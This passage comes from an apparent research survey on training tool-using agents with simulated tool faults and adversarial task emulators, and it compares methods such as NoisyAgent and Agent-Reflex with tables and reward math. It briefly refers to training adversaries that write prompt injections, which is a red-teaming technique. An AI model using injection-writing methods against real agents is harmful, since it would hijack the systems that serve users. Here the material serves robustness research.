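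On a validation set for function calling, the agent trained this way scored 0.458. An agent trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 0.438, even though that set was about 3.3 times the size of the original training data. The first agent also scored 12.3% higher than one trained with an untrained version of the simulator, which wrote new tasks in every epoch. *GenEnv* doesn't specify whether the 12.3% is relative or in percentage points, but the score with the untrained simulator would be about 0.41 or 0.34, below the score with Gemini's tasks in both cases.

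The small simulator did worse than fixed data from Gemini, a stronger model, before the simulator was trained, and two points better afterward. That lead is small but encouraging for trained emulators. Gemini wrote all its tasks before the agent's training began, so the experiment doesn't show how the trained simulator would compare with a frontier model that could adjust its tasks in response to the agent's behavior, a comparison that Kimi-K3 won in AdvSim2Real.

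During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 13.8% to roughly 40–60%. *GenEnv* presents this as evidence that the simulator learned to adjust the difficulty, but the agent was also improving, which alone would raise the rate. The average response grew from 137 to 204 tokens, which suggests the tasks did become more demanding.

*GenEnv* also proves that its reward ranks tasks correctly if the agent attempts each one often enough. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the distances of two tasks' true success rates from one half, with $\Delta_1 < \Delta_2$. After $n$ attempts at each, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most

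$$4\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2\,n\right).$$

Guaranteeing an error below 5% when the distances differ by 0.3 takes about $n = 220$ attempts. Because the bound is loose, far fewer would probably be enough in practice, but the bound gives little assurance about rewards based on a handful of runs.

SEAL adapts the environment to help the agent. In one example, an agent guesses two airport codes, the flight tool reports that no route is available, and the agent gives up. Ordinary reinforcement learning records only a reward of zero. Hu and colleagues instead use fixed rules to label what went wrong in each turn. If a kind of failure recurs, the code adds a hint about it to what the agent sees in the next round, without revealing the answer. The labels also determine how much each run counts in the agent's update.

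After training with SEAL on 400 multi-turn tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent solved 40.25% of 400 new ones without hints, compared with 30.75% after ordinary training on the same tasks. Each figure comes from one training run. SEAL never writes faults, so this isn't evidence that an adversary helps, but it does suggest that knowing why an agent failed is useful. A fault-writing emulator could use similar labels for the causes of failure to choose what the agent should practise next.

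### Faults without a trained adversary

*PIPETTE* gives a practical reason to train adversaries for prompt injections. Searching for each injection with language models costs too much when a developer needs thousands of them for training. That reason is much weaker for ordinary faults, because a few lines of code can produce any number of timeouts.

A prompted model can write the less obvious faults. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with fixed weights to make tool results fail, leave out information, mislead the agent or include irrelevant detail. The model also makes the simulated user vaguer or less consistent. Their method, NoisyAgent, starts with clean runs only. When the agent's success rate with noise comes within five points of its rate without noise, the code makes the noise harder and adds it to more runs, up to half of them.

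The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter agent did on food-delivery tasks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean runs only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every run | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some runs, at a fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Full NoisyAgent | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Adding noise to some of the runs helped a lot, while adjusting the difficulty added only 1.5 points. So for ordinary faults, an emulator that adapts to the agent may have little advantage over a fixed mixture. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of tool noise and user noise. Many of the same researchers also built the test, AgentNoiseBench. Its kinds of tool noise closely resemble those in training, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar faults.

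*Agent-Reflex* tests its agent on the same benchmark after training on faults from its own log. It keeps a task with injected faults only if a program can verify that the agent could still recover, a much stricter validity check than most adversaries face. Its 8B agent averaged 29.1%, compared with 12.3% for the untrained model and 25.9% for NoisyAgent. *Agent-Reflex* also trained on 54,000 example runs, many of which demonstrate how to recover from a mistake, so this result doesn't show that logged faults are better than invented ones. Similarly, *PALADIN* (2025) uses GPT-5 to add recoveries to recorded runs with injected failures.

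*Agent-Reflex* injected only faults that came from visible errors, yet among the types of tool noise, its agent had its largest lead on misleading results that looked normal. Practice with visible faults may therefore help agents handle less obvious ones, although the example runs could also explain the lead.

### Learning to retry

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentRobustBench* that some resilience to faults can come from training on other problems. Their benchmark has 22 kinds of disturbance, each tied to a reported software problem or a published study. Six are runtime faults, in which the first tool call returns an error such as a timeout. Across 21 models, these faults lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average.

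They then trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on the other 16 kinds, including typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. The agent saw no runtime faults in training, but its drop in performance after such faults was 27% smaller than that of an agent trained on clean data. It compared less favorably with the untrained model.

| Training of the 3B model | Accuracy without a fault | Accuracy after a runtime fault |
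|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training on clean data had made the model worse at handling faults, and imitation had almost eliminated the ability. About half of the gain from disturbed tasks therefore came from restoring what the model had lost. A developer who trains an agent only with working tools could easily make it more fragile without noticing.

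The agent trained on disturbed tasks gave up less often. It failed without making a second tool call about 240 times, down from 380, but failed after a wrong second call about 462 times, up from 428. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater persistence. However, their benchmark gives full credit for calling the correct tool again, even after an authentication error, which repeating the call usually wouldn't fix in practice.

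Repeating a call can also do harm. If a taxi request times out after the company has accepted it, a second request books a second taxi. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a call that returns an error never runs, so an agent can repeat it safely. Training with such faults could teach an agent to repeat failed calls, which can cause double bookings with real tools.

Agents may not need training to acquire some of the knowledge they need to handle tool faults. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter agent notes on which tools could replace each other, when to retry and how often it had recovered from each kind of error. On 402 new retail tasks with faults, the notes raised its success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. Reinforcement learning on scripted faults raised it to 26.4% without the notes and 40.8% with them. However, the code updated the notes after each test task based on whether the agent had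 succeeded, and a developer may not know that so quickly after deployment.

### How many faults can an agent learn from?

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter travel-planning agent while a random share of its tool calls returned errors, then tested it with working tools. Error rates up to 5% hardly changed the results, but at 10% training became slower and less stable, and the final agent was clearly worse.

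This measures how much faults interfere with ordinary learning. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the agent had become better at handling them. Even low error rates affect many runs. The example runs used to start the agent's training averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, an error rate of 5% per call affects about 38% of runs, and 10% affects about 62%. The agent also received a message that the tool was not available, when another call would usually have worked, so an agent that took the message literally would have given up unnecessarily.

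NoisyAgent's results are similar. Training with noise in every run left its agent barely better than the untrained model, even on clean tasks, whereas noise in at most half of the runs helped. *Agent-Reflex* adds faults to only a quarter of the runs in its reinforcement-learning stage. The share of runs with noise or faults therefore seems to matter at least as much as the error rate per call, and there is little reason to treat 5% as a general limit.

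Researchers disagree about how to compare clean runs with disturbed ones. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds in all four clean runs but only one of the four disturbed runs. If GRPO compares all eight together, every success has an advantage of 0.77, whether the run was clean or disturbed. NoisyAgent compares the two groups separately. The clean runs have no effect on the update because they all succeeded, and the one successful disturbed run has an advantage of 1.73. *Agent-Reflex* deliberately keeps all the runs in one group so that the disturbed runs aren't compared only with each other. With only two disturbed runs in a group of eight, separate comparisons would also be very noisy.

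### Which red-teaming lessons carry over?

Narrowing should also happen with ordinary tool faults, because the arithmetic behind it depends only on the rewards. If timeouts cause the most failures, an emulator rewarded when the agent fails will drift towards timeouts, and the agent may learn little except to retry. A script avoids this by drawing each kind of fault equally often, as *Agent-Reflex* does, but it can't produce a kind that nobody listed.

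The training signal is likely to disappear with ordinary faults too, but often for the opposite reason. Adversaries that write injections tend to start out too weak, while an emulator that writes faults can easily be too strong. If all of its outputs make the agent fail, the emulator learns as little from GRPO as it would if none did. The agent can also lose its training signal. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that 38% of their training tasks produced no variation in reward unless the agent received partial credit for completing some of the required actions. Without a KL penalty, their training also collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the agent repeated the same calls.

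The value of maximal failure probably doesn't carry over. An attacker who finds an injection that always works can use it every day, so a developer needs to know about it even if it is otherwise rare. Faults happen at their own rates. If fault $k$ occurs in a share $f_k$ of tool calls, makes the agent fail with probability $r_k$ and costs $c_k$ each time, the expected loss per call is

$$\sum_k f_k\, r_k\, c_k.$$

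A failure reward depends only on $r_k$. Suppose one fault always defeats the agent but occurs once in 10,000 calls, while another defeats it 20% of the time and occurs once in 20 calls. The second causes a hundred times as many failures, but an emulator trained to maximise failure would produce the first. The first would be the better choice only if each failure it caused did more than a hundred times as much harm.

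A KL penalty is of limited help, even if the emulator starts out writing faults at realistic rates. In the *Agent-Reflex* log, server errors are 112 times as common as network errors. Suppose again that the agent fails after 10% of server errors and 60% of network errors. With a KL weight of 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the relative frequency of network errors by $e^5$, or about 148, so they become more common than server errors. With a weight of 1, server errors would still be 68 times as common, but training would hardly have changed the emulator. It seems better to choose the kind of fault outside the emulator, at fixed rates, and let training affect only how the emulator writes it.
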